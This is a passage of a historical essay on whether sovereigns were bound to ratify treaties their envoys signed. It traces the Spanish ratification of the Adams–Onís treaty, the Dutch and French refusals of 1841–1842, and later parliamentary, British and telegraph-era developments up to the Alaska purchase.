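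Vives was satisfied with the American answers on the first two points, but Adams refused to make any commitment on the third. Adams then said that if Vives promised unconditionally that Spain would ratify as soon as his messenger reached Madrid, Monroe would ask the Senate whether to accept the late ratification. Vives declined. He said that the answer on South America satisfied him personally, but that his instructions did not allow him to accept it. News of a revolution in Spain had also arrived, and he would not go further without new orders.

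### Adams's case for an absolute obligation

Adams replied on 8 May 1820 in a letter printed in the *Writings of John Quincy Adams* (1917). He argued that the king had an "absolute obligation" to ratify within the six months.

Adams started from the king's unqualified promise, in Onís's full power, to ratify what Onís signed. Only proof that a minister had signed terms his instructions did not allow, he wrote, could release a sovereign from such a promise. Forsyth had already quoted Vattel and Martens for this rule, and the Duke of San Fernando, the Spanish foreign minister, had answered from the same two books. If Adams reported him accurately, San Fernando had altered both. Vattel required a sovereign to have strong reasons for refusing and, in particular, to show that the minister had exceeded his instructions. San Fernando changed the "and" to "or", so that any strong reason would do.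 From Martens he took half a sentence, saying that public treaties do not oblige until ratified, and left out the passage limiting the grounds on which a ruler may justly refuse.

Vives had argued that states often refused to ratify treaties that their ministers had signed with full powers and without disobeying orders. Adams answered that such refusals proved only that "sovereigns have often violated their engagements and their duties". He also denied that Spain could now add the South American condition. Onís had known when he signed that the United States would never agree to it, and the treaty concerned boundaries and claims between the two countries, not Spain's war with its colonies.

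In March 1820, during the revolution in Spain, Ferdinand had accepted the constitution of 1812, which required the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, to consider the treaty before he ratified it. Adams foresaw the objection that the king no longer had the power to keep his promise. He told Forsyth on 25 May that Ferdinand had pledged the nation's faith while his power was unlimited, and that an internal change of government could not undo the pledge.

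Adams, unlike Grotius, accepted that a sovereign could refuse to ratify a treaty if his negotiator had violated secret instructions, so Spain could have won the argument by showing that Onís had disobeyed his. In August 1819 Adams claimed to know that Spain could not show this. He wrote that Onís's last instructions had authorised him to concede far more than he did, on both the land grants and the western boundary. He said that the minister José Pizarro had drafted them and that the King's Council had approved them before they went to Washington. He did not explain how he knew the contents of another government's secret orders. By May 1820 he had better evidence, because he read one of Vives's notes as a formal admission that the terms lay within Onís's instructions.

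According to Hyde de Neuville, the king had signed an order for Onís's arrest, which suggests that someone in Madrid blamed Onís for the result. But the reasons Spain gave for the delay were the need for deliberation and explanations, and the fate of South America. None of these amounted to a charge of disobedience. San Fernando seems to have cited the exception without showing that it applied, so Adams had the stronger argument on this point.

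Adams was less consistent about the legal effect of Spain's signature. In August 1819 he wrote that Onís's signature and the American ratification had already made the treaty as binding on Spain's honour as the king's ratification would. Some months later, in a letter to William Lowndes, who chaired a congressional committee on foreign affairs, he conceded that it was not yet a perfect treaty, because ratification was an essential formality. He compared the unratified treaty to a contract to sell land and the ratified one to the deed that transfers it. A court can order a seller who breaks such a contract to hand over the land and pay damages, but no court could give that order to a king. Adams argued that the United States was therefore entitled to take by force what the treaty would have given it and to charge Spain for the expense.

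Monroe never used this supposed right. In December 1819 he asked Congress for authority to occupy Florida, to be used only if talks with the new Spanish envoy failed. When the talks stalled, he recommended that Congress postpone the matter, partly out of regard for the new constitutional government in Madrid. Forsyth had instructions to show no particular eagerness for ratification and to make it known that, after any further delay, the United States would demand more compensation and again claim the land as far as the Rio Grande.

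On 5 October 1820 the Cortes advised the king to cede the Floridas and declared the three land grants void whether or not he ratified. Ferdinand ratified on 24 October. In his instrument of ratification he repeated that the grants were void and stated that the missed deadline should be no obstacle.

In Adams's view the United States no longer had to accept a ratification given after the six-month deadline, and Monroe put the question to the Senate. Clay and his allies had spent two years attacking the treaty, but on 19 February 1821 the Senate approved it by 40 votes to 4. Adams and Vives exchanged ratifications on 22 February, two years to the day after the signing. In March 1822 Monroe advised Congress that the United States ought to recognise the former Spanish provinces that had won their independence.

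### An obligation on one side only

Adams had anticipated Spain's objection that the United States could not deny the king a freedom it had exercised itself. The United States had withheld ratification from some treaties that its envoys had signed and attached conditions to its ratification of others.

He answered in the instructions of August 1819 that the two governments had made different promises. The United States had reserved the Senate's right to refuse, so it broke no promise if the Senate voted a treaty down. The king of Spain had sole power to ratify and had promised to use it. The editorial notes to the *Treaty of Amity, Settlement, and Limits* also conclude from the two documents that Spain's obligation to ratify was very close to a legal one, while the United States could withhold ratification at its discretion.

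This is coherent as long as both sides know when they sign that only one of them is committed. Onís did know, since Adams had sent him a copy of the American full power five days before the signing.

The imbalance was also brief. Adams dated Spain's obligation to ratify from Onís's signature and the American ratification together, not from the signature alone, and the two were only three days apart. If the Senate had refused, the king would have been free to refuse too, even under the passage from Martens that Adams quoted, which allows a ruler to withhold ratification when the other party does so. Adams left out this second exception when he summarised the passage for Vives, although it was his best reply to the charge of unfairness.

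Adams's reliance on the wording of the full power is more doubtful. Bynkershoek had pointed out eighty years earlier that full powers followed a standing formula, and Ferdinand's government evidently still treated the wording that way. In December 1819 it put the same solemn promise into Vives's full power while declining to honour the one it had given Onís. Adams could fairly say that a promise copied from an older document keeps its force, but Spain could say with some justice that few governments still took those words to rule out reviewing a treaty before ratifying it.

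Adams's dismissal of contrary practice is the weakest part of his case. He treated every refusal to ratify as a breach of duty unless there was proof that the negotiator had disobeyed instructions. But the need for ratification had come from custom, and a custom changes when enough states depart from it and others tolerate the departure. The contrary practice included American conduct. When Monroe defended the Senate's deletion to Harrowby in 1804, he argued that a treaty was not binding until ratified and did not mention a duty to ratify. Spain had also experienced American delay. The Senate wavered over a claims convention that the two countries signed in 1802, and they did not exchange ratifications until December 1818.

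Spain also had a fair point about the land grants. Read literally, Article 8 did not annul the grants to Alagón and Puñonrostro, but Adams wanted the king to accept that it did. He had good evidence that both negotiators intended to annul them, and he had told Forsyth not to make the declaration a condition. Still, the Spanish government was right when it said in August 1819 that the Americans had themselves prompted some of the questions it wanted answered.

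Even if Adams was correct about Spain, his argument left little of the general duty to ratify. It made the duty depend on the form of each government and the wording of each full power, so the duty bound only rulers who held the whole power of ratification and had promised in advance how they would use it. Any state could escape it by giving its legislature a vote and leaving the royal promise out of its envoys' papers. Spain had taken the first step by the time Ferdinand ratified.

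Britain had no such promise when it next made an important treaty with the United States. It had already persuaded Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands to let its navy search their ships for slaves, as Monroe explained in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Slave Trade Convention* (1824). The Americans had long resisted a right of search. But in June 1823 Adams sent Richard Rush, the American minister in London, a draft convention that treated the slave trade as piracy, and Rush signed an agreement there on 13 March 1824.

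In a *Special Message* of 30 April, Monroe asked the Senate to act as quickly as it could, in deference to British wishes. According to Boyle (1971), the Senate approved the convention only with amendments. The British government could not complain of a broken promise, since the United States had made none. Britain rejected the amended text, and the convention never came into force.

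## The Dutch and French refusals of 1841–1842

In August 1841, Prussia signed a customs treaty that the Dutch government had requested, but William II, king of the Netherlands, declined to ratify it. Prussia had less reason to expect a refusal than Britain had in 1824, when it knew that the Senate might reject whatever an American envoy signed.

### Luxembourg and the customs union

Luxembourg had the same ruler as the Netherlands but belonged to the German Confederation, a league of 39 states. The Dutch government wanted it to join the Zollverein, the customs union that Prussia led. Sturmhoefel's *Der deutsche Zollverein* (1906) explains that Prussia at first refused, partly because of Luxembourg's exposed position. Prussia reconsidered when the Dutch threatened to let Luxembourg run its own customs, which would have made it an ideal base for smugglers. Luxembourg might also have formed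 a customs union with Belgium instead.

Envoys signed the treaty at Berlin on 8 August 1841, and people in Luxembourg expected to enter the customs union on 1 October. Prussian officials had already arrived to prepare for the change. On 22 September the Oberdeutsche Zeitung, a Karlsruhe newspaper, reported that the preparations had suddenly stopped and Prussia had recalled its officials because the Dutch king would not ratify the treaty.

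The Spectator's *The King of Holland and the Prussian Customs Union*, published in London on 27 November, gives an earlier date for the refusal. In its account, a Mr von Scherff left The Hague on 7 August and reached Berlin on the 10th, carrying the king's refusal. If those dates were right, the king would have rejected the treaty a day before his envoys signed it. Scherff more likely travelled in September, since German newspapers were still treating the refusal as news in the middle of that month.

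Scherff told Prussia that the king would ratify only if he received firm assurances about Luxembourg's existing trade with Belgium, a demand the Dutch had not made before the signing. In a later note to the foreign diplomats at The Hague, the Dutch government gave great weight to opinion in Luxembourg. Prussia had blamed the opposition there on one party. The government replied that only a party wanted the union and that most of the country opposed it, as the king had discovered when he toured it. The Spectator suspected that Hanover had also warned William about the union's threat to his independence. But it thought his concern for local opinion was largely sincere, because a strong party in Luxembourg would have preferred to belong to Belgium and he needed to make himself popular.

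The note also claimed that the law of nations cannot require a sovereign to add his signature "as a mere matter of form" once he is convinced that a treaty harms the people for whom he negotiated it. Ferdinand and Isabella in 1503, and Sweden's envoys in 1667, had justified their refusals by accusing a negotiator of disobeying orders, but William accused nobody. He did not claim that he could refuse for any reason. His argument was close to Vattel's rule that a sovereign needs strong reasons to refuse, without Vattel's demand for proof that the envoy had exceeded his instructions.

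The German press still held to the older duty to ratify. A correspondent in Luxembourg, whose report the Oberdeutsche Zeitung reprinted, wrote that people normally considered a treaty binding once it had reached this stage. A government could refuse only if the text contained terms it had not known and approved beforehand. This text contained none, because Prussia and its partners had accepted the Dutch proposals unchanged.

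In The Hague, the foreign minister, Verstolk van Soelen, said he could not take responsibility for the damage to relations with Germany and asked to resign. Another correspondent, writing from the Rhine, wanted Germany to close its inland trade routes to the Dutch. He complained that Germany had let a neighbour it could easily crush treat it with contempt.

The two sides instead signed a second treaty at The Hague on 8 February 1842, exactly six months after the first signing. The US State Department's *Section II.—Luxemburg (Art. 40 to 41)* records the date and place. Luxembourg adopted Prussian consumption taxes, put its customs administration under Prussian control and let Prussia represent it in the union. Sturmhoefel lists no guarantee for trade with Belgium among these terms, so William may have gained little except time. Sturmhoefel also omits the refusal, going straight from long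 negotiations to the second signing.

François Guizot, the French foreign minister, defended William. His *Mémoires pour servir à l'Histoire de mon temps (Tome 6)*, published in 1864, reproduces a letter he wrote to his ambassador in London early in 1842. In it he said that six weeks earlier he had upheld the Dutch king's right to refuse a ratification, although nothing outside had forced the king to refuse. He called this defence entirely disinterested, but only his own word supports that claim. One of the German reports had complained of French influence in Luxembourg, so he was perhaps not impartial. By the time he wrote the letter, he also needed the precedent for his own government's refusal.

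### The French Chamber and the right of search

France had helped to propose the treaty that put Guizot in difficulty. In December 1838, French and British diplomats invited Austria, Prussia and Russia to join them in suppressing the slave trade at sea. Under conventions of 1831 and 1833, France and Britain could already use their warships to search each other's merchant ships on suspicion of slave-trading. According to Hansard, Lord Aberdeen, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that the new treaty added only a wider area of search.

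Lord Palmerston told the Commons, in another debate recorded in Hansard, that by the end of the summer of 1841 the slave-trade treaty needed only signatures and some formalities. But Guizot would not sign it while Palmerston was in office. Many French people still resented the treaty on Egypt that Palmerston had made with Austria, Prussia and Russia in July 1840, which left France isolated. When Aberdeen succeeded Palmerston and asked about the slave-trade treaty, Guizot agreed to it at once. On 20 November he sent full powers to the Count of Sainte-Aulaire, his ambassador in London, and the five envoys signed on 20 December 1841. Their governments had two months to exchange ratifications.

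The French Chamber of Deputies, the elected house, turned against the treaty in January. Adolphe Billault, an opposition deputy, proposed an amendment that condemned both the new treaty and the two older conventions. Adolphe Thiers had been minister of commerce when France concluded the convention of 1833 and had not objected to it, but he now attacked the right of search in the name of neutral shipping. Admiral Lalande spoke for the navy, which disliked seeing British officers board French ships. Guizot recalls that only one member of the opposition, Tracy, defended the older conventions as indispensable.

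Guizot's conservative supporters opposed the treaty but did not want to bring him down. One of them, Jacques Lefebvre, drafted a gentler amendment that approved of France's part in suppressing the slave trade and expressed confidence that the government would protect French commerce and the independence of the flag. The Chamber adopted it almost unanimously.

Guizot had the archives searched to find out what the deputies were so angry about. In eleven years French merchants had made 17 complaints about searches, and five or six of them had obtained redress. The records were patchy, and he found fairly precise figures on British searches for only two years. On the west coast of Africa, British cruisers had searched five French ships in 1838 and eleven in 1839, while French cruisers had searched eight British ships in 1838. He concluded that the real cause of the anger was resentment over Egypt.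 Even allowing for gaps in the records, 17 complaints in eleven years are too few to explain a nearly unanimous vote.

During the debate he told the deputies that he regarded ratification as "a serious act, a free act", not a pure formality. In context, he was warning the Chamber that its opinion could embarrass the government, but that the crown would remain free to ratify however the deputies voted. He then gave reasons for ratifying. France had proposed the treaty three years earlier, the other powers had accepted it at France's request, and the negotiators had met their objections. Declining to ratify now, he argued, would damage the government's authority and the country's honour. The deputies approved of his defence of the crown's freedom but voted against the treaty.

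Guizot put his general policy of peace with Britain above this one treaty. He decided to postpone ratification and ask for changes that would either make the treaty acceptable to the Chambers or lead to its annulment. In arguing with Britain, he now relied on the same freedom that he had claimed for the crown against the deputies.

### Aberdeen's claim and Guizot's answers

Sainte-Aulaire next saw Aberdeen after news of the debate had reached London. By his account, Aberdeen said that events in the French Chambers did not concern him. Aberdeen said he regarded the treaty as ratified, because neither delay nor refusal was conceivable, and that the Queen would speak to that effect when she opened Parliament.

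Taken literally, Aberdeen's claim made the exchange of ratifications pointless, although all five powers had agreed on a date for it. He may have meant only that a government which had proposed a treaty and ordered its signature could not honourably refuse to ratify it. Palmerston soon made that argument in public.

Sainte-Aulaire gave a political answer. He said he would expect such language from Prince Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, who detested parliamentary government, but that Britain enjoyed the advantages of a parliament and ought to respect the inconveniences too.

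Guizot argued from the general legal rule that any sovereign may refuse to ratify a treaty after his envoy has signed it. If William could refuse simply because he chose to, France could certainly refuse after its government had fought for the treaty in the Chamber and lost. This argument works only if international law gives every sovereign that freedom, whatever his envoy's papers contain. William's refusal was weak evidence that it does, because it was a single case and many Germans had condemned it.

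He then reminded Sainte-Aulaire that the full powers of 20 November authorised the ambassador to sign "subject to our ratifications". This argument relied on the document itself, so it could help France even if the general law was against it, because the other powers could read the reservation before they signed. Adams had defended the United States in a similar way in 1819. Ferdinand VII could not have used the same argument, because his envoy's full powers contained a promise to ratify.

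The French wording was also weaker than the American. Adams's full power had explicitly allowed for a refusal by the Senate, while the French phrase reserved ratification without stating that the king might refuse it. Aberdeen could have replied that rulers had reserved ratification for generations while accepting a duty to give it, though he does not seem to have pressed the point. The full powers therefore proved only that Sainte-Aulaire's signature had not completed the treaty. To show that France could refuse for domestic reasons, Guizot still needed his general rule, or at least evidence that both governments understood the reservation as a free choice.

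### Four ratifications out of five

The British cabinet rejected the changes that Guizot wanted. The changes were minor, but French politicians had been accusing Britain of using the slave trade as a pretext for controlling the seas, and Aberdeen said that amending the treaty in response to these accusations would be a humiliation. Guizot writes that he did not regret the rejection. He told Sainte-Aulaire to ask for nothing and press for nothing, because France needed time most of all.

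On 17 February he set out what France could accept. He would be content for all five powers to postpone their ratifications indefinitely. He would not oppose a postponement to a fixed date, but he could not promise to ratify when that date came. He preferred that the other four exchange ratifications and leave the protocol, the formal record of the exchange, open for France. France and Britain would meanwhile continue under the conventions of 1831 and 1833.

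The envoys met at the Foreign Office on 19 February, a day before the deadline, and Sainte-Aulaire announced that he had no ratification to exchange. Aberdeen objected that France had changed its position. Guizot had earlier been ready to ratify at once if he got his changes, which suggested that he would eventually ratify without them. Sainte-Aulaire refused to offer any commitment or hope, and insisted on a record that left France completely independent. Aberdeen accepted this and asked only that Guizot not bind himself to reservations he might later be glad to drop. At the suggestion of the Russian envoy, Baron Brünnow, the record stated briefly that the French plenipotentiary had not brought a ratification, that the other four had exchanged theirs, and that the protocol remained open for France.

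Within a few weeks Aberdeen went from regarding the treaty as ratified to agreeing that France had promised nothing. He could concede this partly because the treaty had five signatories. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia brought it into force among themselves in 1842, so the French refusal excluded only French ships. The 1824 slave-trade convention between Britain and the United States had failed altogether when Britain rejected the Senate's amendments.

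Two days later Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, laid the treaty before the Commons. According to Hansard, he said France might still join "if she thought fit". He hoped it would, but admitted that the French government had given him no assurance. Aberdeen told the Lords that his first duty was to avoid adding to the difficulties.

Palmerston, now in opposition, stated the duty to ratify almost in its old form. He said that, in the usual practice of governments, a sovereign could refuse to ratify only if his envoy had lacked authority to negotiate and conclude the treaty, or had exceeded or violated his instructions. France had neither excuse, since its government had proposed the draft jointly with Britain and its ambassador must have had orders to sign. He added that no "consideration of a local character" could justify a refusal, even if the ministry's survival depended on it.

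Palmerston was right about the facts, since Guizot's memoirs confirm that the French king and cabinet had agreed to the signature. But he did not mention the reservation in Sainte-Aulaire's full powers. He also appealed to the usual practice of governments without mentioning the Dutch king's refusal a few months earlier. Palmerston had left office before the signing, and Peel and Aberdeen, who were now conducting British policy, expressed regret and hope and did not accuse France of breaking an obligation.

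### The final refusal

French deputies continued to object to the right of search on the slightest pretext, and after the general election of July 1842 Guizot could see that the new Chamber would be as hostile as the old one. On 27 September he wrote to the French ambassador in Vienna that the treaty was dead for France and that no change to the text could revive it.

Guizot now wanted to close the protocol that he had been glad to leave open in February. An open protocol implied that France might still ratify, and his opponents would use that when they attacked the conventions of 1831 and 1833, which he intended to defend. British ministers were willing to see it closed but would not propose it, because they feared the anti-slavery members of Parliament. Guizot therefore asked Austria to make the request.

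The two governments then spent weeks discussing whether France should give its reasons. Peel thought a bare refusal would sound dictatorial and suggested that France explain that the Chambers had expressed an opinion which a constitutional monarch had to take into account. Many in France had come to believe that the British were hypocrites who hid their ambitions behind a humanitarian cause. Aberdeen thought that if France gave such opinions as its reason in front of the other powers, Britain would have to reject them publicly. Guizot sent Sainte-Aulaire two drafts, one without reasons and one that referred only to "grave and notorious facts" since the signature.

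Some members of the British cabinet still wanted to send a sharp reply, but Aberdeen refused. By 8 November he and Sainte-Aulaire had agreed that the ambassador would state in a written note that France would not ratify, now or later. Aberdeen would communicate the note to the other envoys the next day and close the protocol without comment. In Sainte-Aulaire's reports of these talks, British ministers complain about France's manners and motives, but none argues that France has a legal duty to ratify.

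### What the refusals changed

Guizot's own documents suggest he was wrong to claim that France had escaped recrimination from the other powers and any harm to its good relations with Britain. Sainte-Aulaire, the ambassador, had warned him that British people increasingly believed the French hated them and were beginning to return the feeling. He also thought that any attempt to alter the older conventions would lead to a break in diplomatic relations. Aberdeen complained that Guizot's letters read as if France were the injured party.

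The British press was harsher than the ministers. On 19 November 1842 The Spectator accused France of a "discreditable endeavour to shuffle out of a distinct engagement". It conceded that France's case had improved since the summer, when Britain made a slave-trade treaty with the United States without a mutual right of search. France could now ask why it should accept searches that the Americans did not. But even before it had this argument, France had shown that it meant to withdraw, so The Spectator judged that the argument "saves her position" but "does not save her honour". The magazine still thought it would be silly to press France, because in its view the slave-trade treaties had done little to check the trade. It treated the idea of going to war over the matter as a joke.

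The same article said that France had first excused itself by claiming a misunderstanding between its ambassador and its foreign minister. But Guizot says that he authorised the signature without hesitation and defended it in the Chamber. The writer may have been misinformed, or he may have expected to hear the excuse that rulers had traditionally given and that Palmerston still accepted.

One weekly magazine is weak evidence of British opinion after November, and ministers spoke gently in February partly because they still hoped that France would ratify. The safer conclusion is that the refusal caused real irritation but no rupture, and that Guizot understated the damage in his own favour when he used the phrase "slightest harm".

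The law remained unsettled after these refusals. In 1842 a former British foreign secretary told the Commons that a sovereign had only two acceptable grounds for refusing to ratify, and a German newspaper had printed a very similar rule the year before. But the Dutch and French governments had openly refused to ratify treaties, had not blamed their envoys, and had claimed a right to refuse. Prussia responded by negotiating again. Britain had strong reason to insist on a duty to ratify, but it acknowledged French independence at the conference and went ahead with the other three powers.

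The two cases also do not fit neatly with Waldock's view that ratification became discretionary as a means of parliamentary control. William made his own decision after listening to opinion in Luxembourg. Guizot told the deputies that the freedom to ratify belonged to the crown and that their vote could not remove it. The Chamber had no formal power over ratification, but it could make a minister's position so difficult that he used the crown's freedom as the deputies wished.

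A government could no longer refuse a treaty once it had exchanged ratifications. In 1843 the new Chamber pressed Guizot to end the conventions of 1831 and 1833, which contained the same right of search. He answered that once states have concluded, ratified and carried out a treaty, they can undo it only by common agreement or by war. He saw no chance of British agreement then, so French and British cruisers went on searching the other country's merchant ships.

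## Parliaments, the telegraph and the textbooks, 1831–1914

The French Chamber that embarrassed Guizot in 1842 had no legal power to stop the king from ratifying a treaty. The Belgian chambers had held such a power since 1831, and legislatures in Germany and France gained versions of it in the 1870s. Lawyers most often credit parliaments with turning ratification into a free decision. The other usual explanation is distance, since a government that needed weeks to reach its envoy wanted to inspect his work before committing itself. If distance was the main reason, the decision to ratify should have mattered less once governments could instruct their envoys by telegraph.

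### Which treaties needed a vote

Szymański thinks the American and French Revolutions ended the duty to ratify. The American Congress and the French National Convention briefly held the treaty-making power themselves. This proved impractical, and the United States kept only the Senate's vote. Szymański argues that nobody could still treat ratification as obligatory once an assembly deliberated about it, since there is little point in deliberating if the assembly has to agree.

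European constitutions adopted this idea only in part. Article 68 of the Belgian constitution of 1831 let the king make treaties of peace, alliance and commerce, and tell the chambers about them once the country's interest and safety permitted. But commercial treaties, and any that might burden the state or bind individual Belgians, had no effect until the chambers approved them. The king could cede, exchange or acquire territory only under a statute.

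The French constitutional law of 16 July 1875 borrowed much of this wording. Under Article 8 the president negotiated and ratified treaties, but both chambers had to vote on those that made peace, regulated commerce, committed public money, or concerned personal status or the property of French citizens abroad. Territorial changes again required a statute. The French list included peace treaties, which the Belgian constitution left largely to the king. It did not mention alliances, and in the 1890s French ministers concluded a secret military convention with Russia without asking the chambers.

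Under the German constitution of 1871, the consent a treaty needed depended on its subject. Article 11 empowered the Emperor to represent the empire abroad, make peace and enter into alliances. If a treaty dealt with something on which the empire could legislate, such as customs, patents or railways, he needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the council of the state governments, to conclude it. The treaty also needed the approval of the Reichstag, the elected house, to be valid. A tariff agreement could therefore require more consent than a military alliance. Bismarck, for example, made a secret alliance with Austria-Hungary in 1879 without going to the Reichstag.

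The three texts also differed on the status of a treaty that parliament had not approved. In Belgium it had no effect, and in France it was not definitive. The German rule was harder to interpret, because Article 11 required the Bundesrat's consent for a treaty's conclusion and the Reichstag's approval for its validity. Paul Laband, the leading commentator on the constitution, took "validity" to mean validity inside Germany. On his reading, the Emperor could bind the empire to another state without the Reichstag but could not enforce the treaty at home. Other German lawyers thought that a treaty without the Reichstag's approval did not bind the empire at all.

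Legislatures used these powers. In July 1892 the French government signed a commercial agreement with Switzerland, and in December the Chamber of Deputies rejected it. The two countries fought a tariff war until 1895. The Swiss had reason to be angry, but they could have known from Article 8 that a signature did not make a commercial agreement final.

A parliament can also control a treaty by voting before it is signed. In 1839 the Belgian government had to accept a settlement with the Netherlands that gave up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg. It asked the chambers for a law authorising the king to sign, which they passed before the signing in April. If every government had done this, the duty to ratify could have survived alongside parliamentary votes on treaties.

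### What a missing vote meant to the other state

To avoid misunderstandings, governments could state in the treaty itself that it needed parliamentary approval. *Constitutional limitations on the Treatymaking Power* (1941) counts more than thirty treaties made by South American states between 1860 and 1913 that required ratification according to the parties' constitutions. Such clauses were unusual in Europe.

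Without such a clause, it was unclear whether a ruler who ratified without the required vote had bound his state. Some jurists, citing a Roman law maxim, held that anyone who makes a contract ought to know the other party's legal condition, so a foreign government that ignored a published constitution had itself to blame. Others held that states could rely on a head of state's ratification without studying his country's law. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice criticized the first view because he saw no principled way to separate states with well-known constitutions from states with obscure ones.

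*Constitutional limitations on the Treatymaking Power* takes the middle position that a state may repudiate a treaty as unconstitutional if it does so within a reasonable time and before either side has begun to carry the treaty out. If it waits too long, the treaty binds it. This is a sensible rule for a defective ratification, but it has little bearing on whether a state may refuse to ratify in the first place. Even lawyers who thought that a ruler's ratification bound his country without a vote could agree that he was entitled to wait for a vote before ratifying.

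Parliamentary oversight therefore explains some refusals well. In a country with a clause like the Belgian one, a government that signed a commercial treaty could not honestly promise to ratify it. But legal limits on a ruler's treaty power were older than the revolutions. The French jurist Chailley pointed out that under the old monarchy, French kings were not supposed to give away territory without the consent of the Estates-General, the kingdom's assembly. *Constitutional limitations on the Treatymaking Power* disputes his views, replying that foreign governments did not think such rules determined whether a treaty was valid. Britain tried and failed to have the Estates-General summoned to approve the peace of Utrecht in 1713, yet nobody argued that the peace was void without their consent.

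Governments also declined to ratify when no legislature had objected. *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* lists three agreements that American representatives signed but presidents never sent to the Senate: a treaty of 1853 with Mexico on a passage across the isthmus of Tehuantepec, an extradition treaty of 1872 with Colombia, and a trade-mark convention of 1885 with Switzerland. The American envoy signed the Mexican treaty on 21 March 1853, seventeen days after Franklin Pierce had replaced the president who appointed him. Parliamentary oversight cannot directly explain these cases or the Dutch king's refusal in 1841.

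The freedom to refuse ratification began with legislatures and may have spread to monarchs and presidents indirectly, through the exchange of ratifications. A government that could not exchange ratifications until a foreign legislature had voted had little reason to regard itself as already committed. John Quincy Adams had tried to hold Spain to a duty to ratify that did not bind the United States. As more states acquired parliaments with a vote on treaties, the simplest way to restore equality was to let every state refuse. This explanation is inferred from how the exchange works.

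### Britain and the Declaration of London

In Britain the Crown could negotiate, sign and ratify treaties without a vote in Parliament. Britain had no regular rule for laying treaties before Parliament until after the First World War. Parliament's influence came from its control over legislation and taxes, because a treaty could not by itself change English law or alter a duty. In 1713 the House of Commons used this control against a commercial treaty with France. Two of the treaty's articles depended on a bill to lower British duties, and the Commons rejected the bill by 194 votes to 185. The articles never took effect, although the Crown had made the treaty lawfully.

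Sir Robert Phillimore, an Admiralty judge and author of a well-known treatise on international law, applied the same principle in 1879. A Belgian mail steamer, the Parlement Belge, had collided with a British tug off Dover. The Crown had agreed in a postal convention to treat such steamers as warships, which would have prevented the tug's owners from suing. Phillimore held that the Crown could not take away their right to sue by a treaty that Parliament had not confirmed. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision the next year, but on a different ground.

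Ministers sometimes asked Parliament for approval even when the law did not clearly require it. Lord Salisbury's 1890 agreement with Germany ceded Heligoland, an island in the North Sea, subject to Parliament's assent. Some politicians objected that he was giving away one of the Crown's powers.

The most important treaty Britain signed but failed to ratify before 1914 was the Declaration of London. Ten naval powers met in London in December 1908 to agree on the rules of naval war, including when a fleet could blockade a coast and which neutral cargoes it could seize. They had planned an international court to hear appeals from national prize courts, which decide whether a navy has lawfully captured a ship or its cargo. Britain did not want to send its cases to this court until the states had settled which law it would apply. The delegates signed the Declaration on 26 February 1909.

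Opponents in Britain argued that the rules would endanger the country's food supply. The Declaration allowed a navy to seize food on neutral ships bound for an enemy's armed forces or a place that served as their base. A hostile government might claim that almost any British port was such a base. Shipowners, merchants and retired admirals joined the campaign, and Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, promised that the government would not ratify until Parliament had debated the Declaration.

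The Crown could have ratified the Declaration on its own authority, but British courts could not send appeals to the new international court without a statute. The government therefore introduced the Naval Prize Bill, which led to a fight over the Declaration as well. The Commons passed the bill in 1911. On 12 December the House of Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 53, and Britain did not ratify.

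Legally, the Lords had rejected only a bill about courts, and the government could have tried to pass it again over their objection under the Parliament Act, which had become law that August. But ministers decided that ratification was no longer worth the political trouble. Guizot had made much the same calculation in 1842. The British Parliament, however, had more leverage over its government than the French Chamber had over his, because the court that gave the Declaration much of its purpose could not work for Britain without legislation.

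The United States Senate consented to the Declaration in April 1912, but the President did not complete the ratification, and none of the ten signatories ever ratified it. When war began in August 1914, Britain announced that it would apply the Declaration with its own changes. It kept altering the rules to tighten the blockade of Germany and abandoned them in 1916. If Britain had ratified the Declaration, Germany and the neutral states could have called those changes breaches of a treaty.

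Britain left the treaty unratified because of what happened at home after the signing, not because distance had weakened its control over its delegates. The conference met in London, where the government could supervise its representatives from day to day, and ministers knew exactly what the delegates were signing.

### Ghent and New Orleans

Distance mattered much more in the talks that ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States. The American envoys at Ghent, in what is now Belgium, were several weeks by sea from Washington. Their original orders were to insist that the British navy stop seizing sailors from American ships. President Madison's government dropped that demand in June 1814, but its letter reached them only in August. For the rest of the talks they had to judge for themselves what Washington would accept.

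The British negotiators were only a few days from London, so they sent American proposals home and waited for ministers to tell them how to reply. The British government had therefore considered the terms in detail before its envoys signed the treaty on 24 December 1814, whereas Madison's government had not seen the final text.

Under Article 1, fighting would end only when both governments had ratified, and the last article required them to ratify without alteration. Britain had good reason to want that requirement, since the Senate had changed the treaties Britain had signed with the United States in 1794 and 1803. The Prince Regent ratified before the end of December. The treaty reached New York by ship on 11 February 1815, and the Senate approved it unanimously on the 16th. The two sides exchanged ratifications in Washington on the 17th.

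Meanwhile a British army had attacked New Orleans on 8 January and lost about 2,000 men, killed, wounded or missing. Under Article 1 the two countries were still at war, although people often describe the battle as having taken place after the war. Ending the war at signature would not have prevented the battle, because it took place only fifteen days after the signing and the news took about seven weeks to reach even New York.

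The negotiators understood this difficulty and provided for it at sea. Article 2 required each side to return ships captured after a set period, to allow time for news of the ratifications to spread. The period was twelve days off much of the North American coast and 120 days in the most remote waters.

Ghent partly supports the argument from distance. An American president could hardly have promised to accept whatever five men agreed to on the other side of the Atlantic. But Britain also ratified the treaty, even though it had supervised its envoys throughout. The whole process took under eight weeks, most of which was spent carrying the treaty across the ocean. Distance better explains what Madison had to do between receiving the treaty and ratifying it than why the treaty required ratification by both sides.

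Slow communications made it risky to trust an envoy, but they could also be a reason to act before his government had ratified what he signed. When envoys in London signed the 1840 convention on Egypt, they recorded in a separate protocol that the capitals were far apart and that exchanging ratifications would take time. They therefore agreed to begin the first measures at once.

### What the telegraph changed

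A working telegraph cable crossed the English Channel in 1851, and a lasting one crossed the Atlantic in 1866. A government could now read an envoy's proposed terms and send an answer in days, even when he was on another continent. If it approved the text before he signed, it no longer needed ratification to find out what he had conceded.

In March 1867 Eduard de Stoeckl, the Russian minister in Washington, cabled the main terms of the Alaska sale to St Petersburg. On the evening of the 29th he told William Seward, the American secretary of state, that the tsar had approved, and they signed the treaty before dawn. The treaty nevertheless required both countries to ratify it within three months. The Senate approved it on 9 April, and the two governments exchanged ratifications on 20 June. The House of Representatives, which had no vote on the treaty, did not agree to pay for Alaska until July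 1868.

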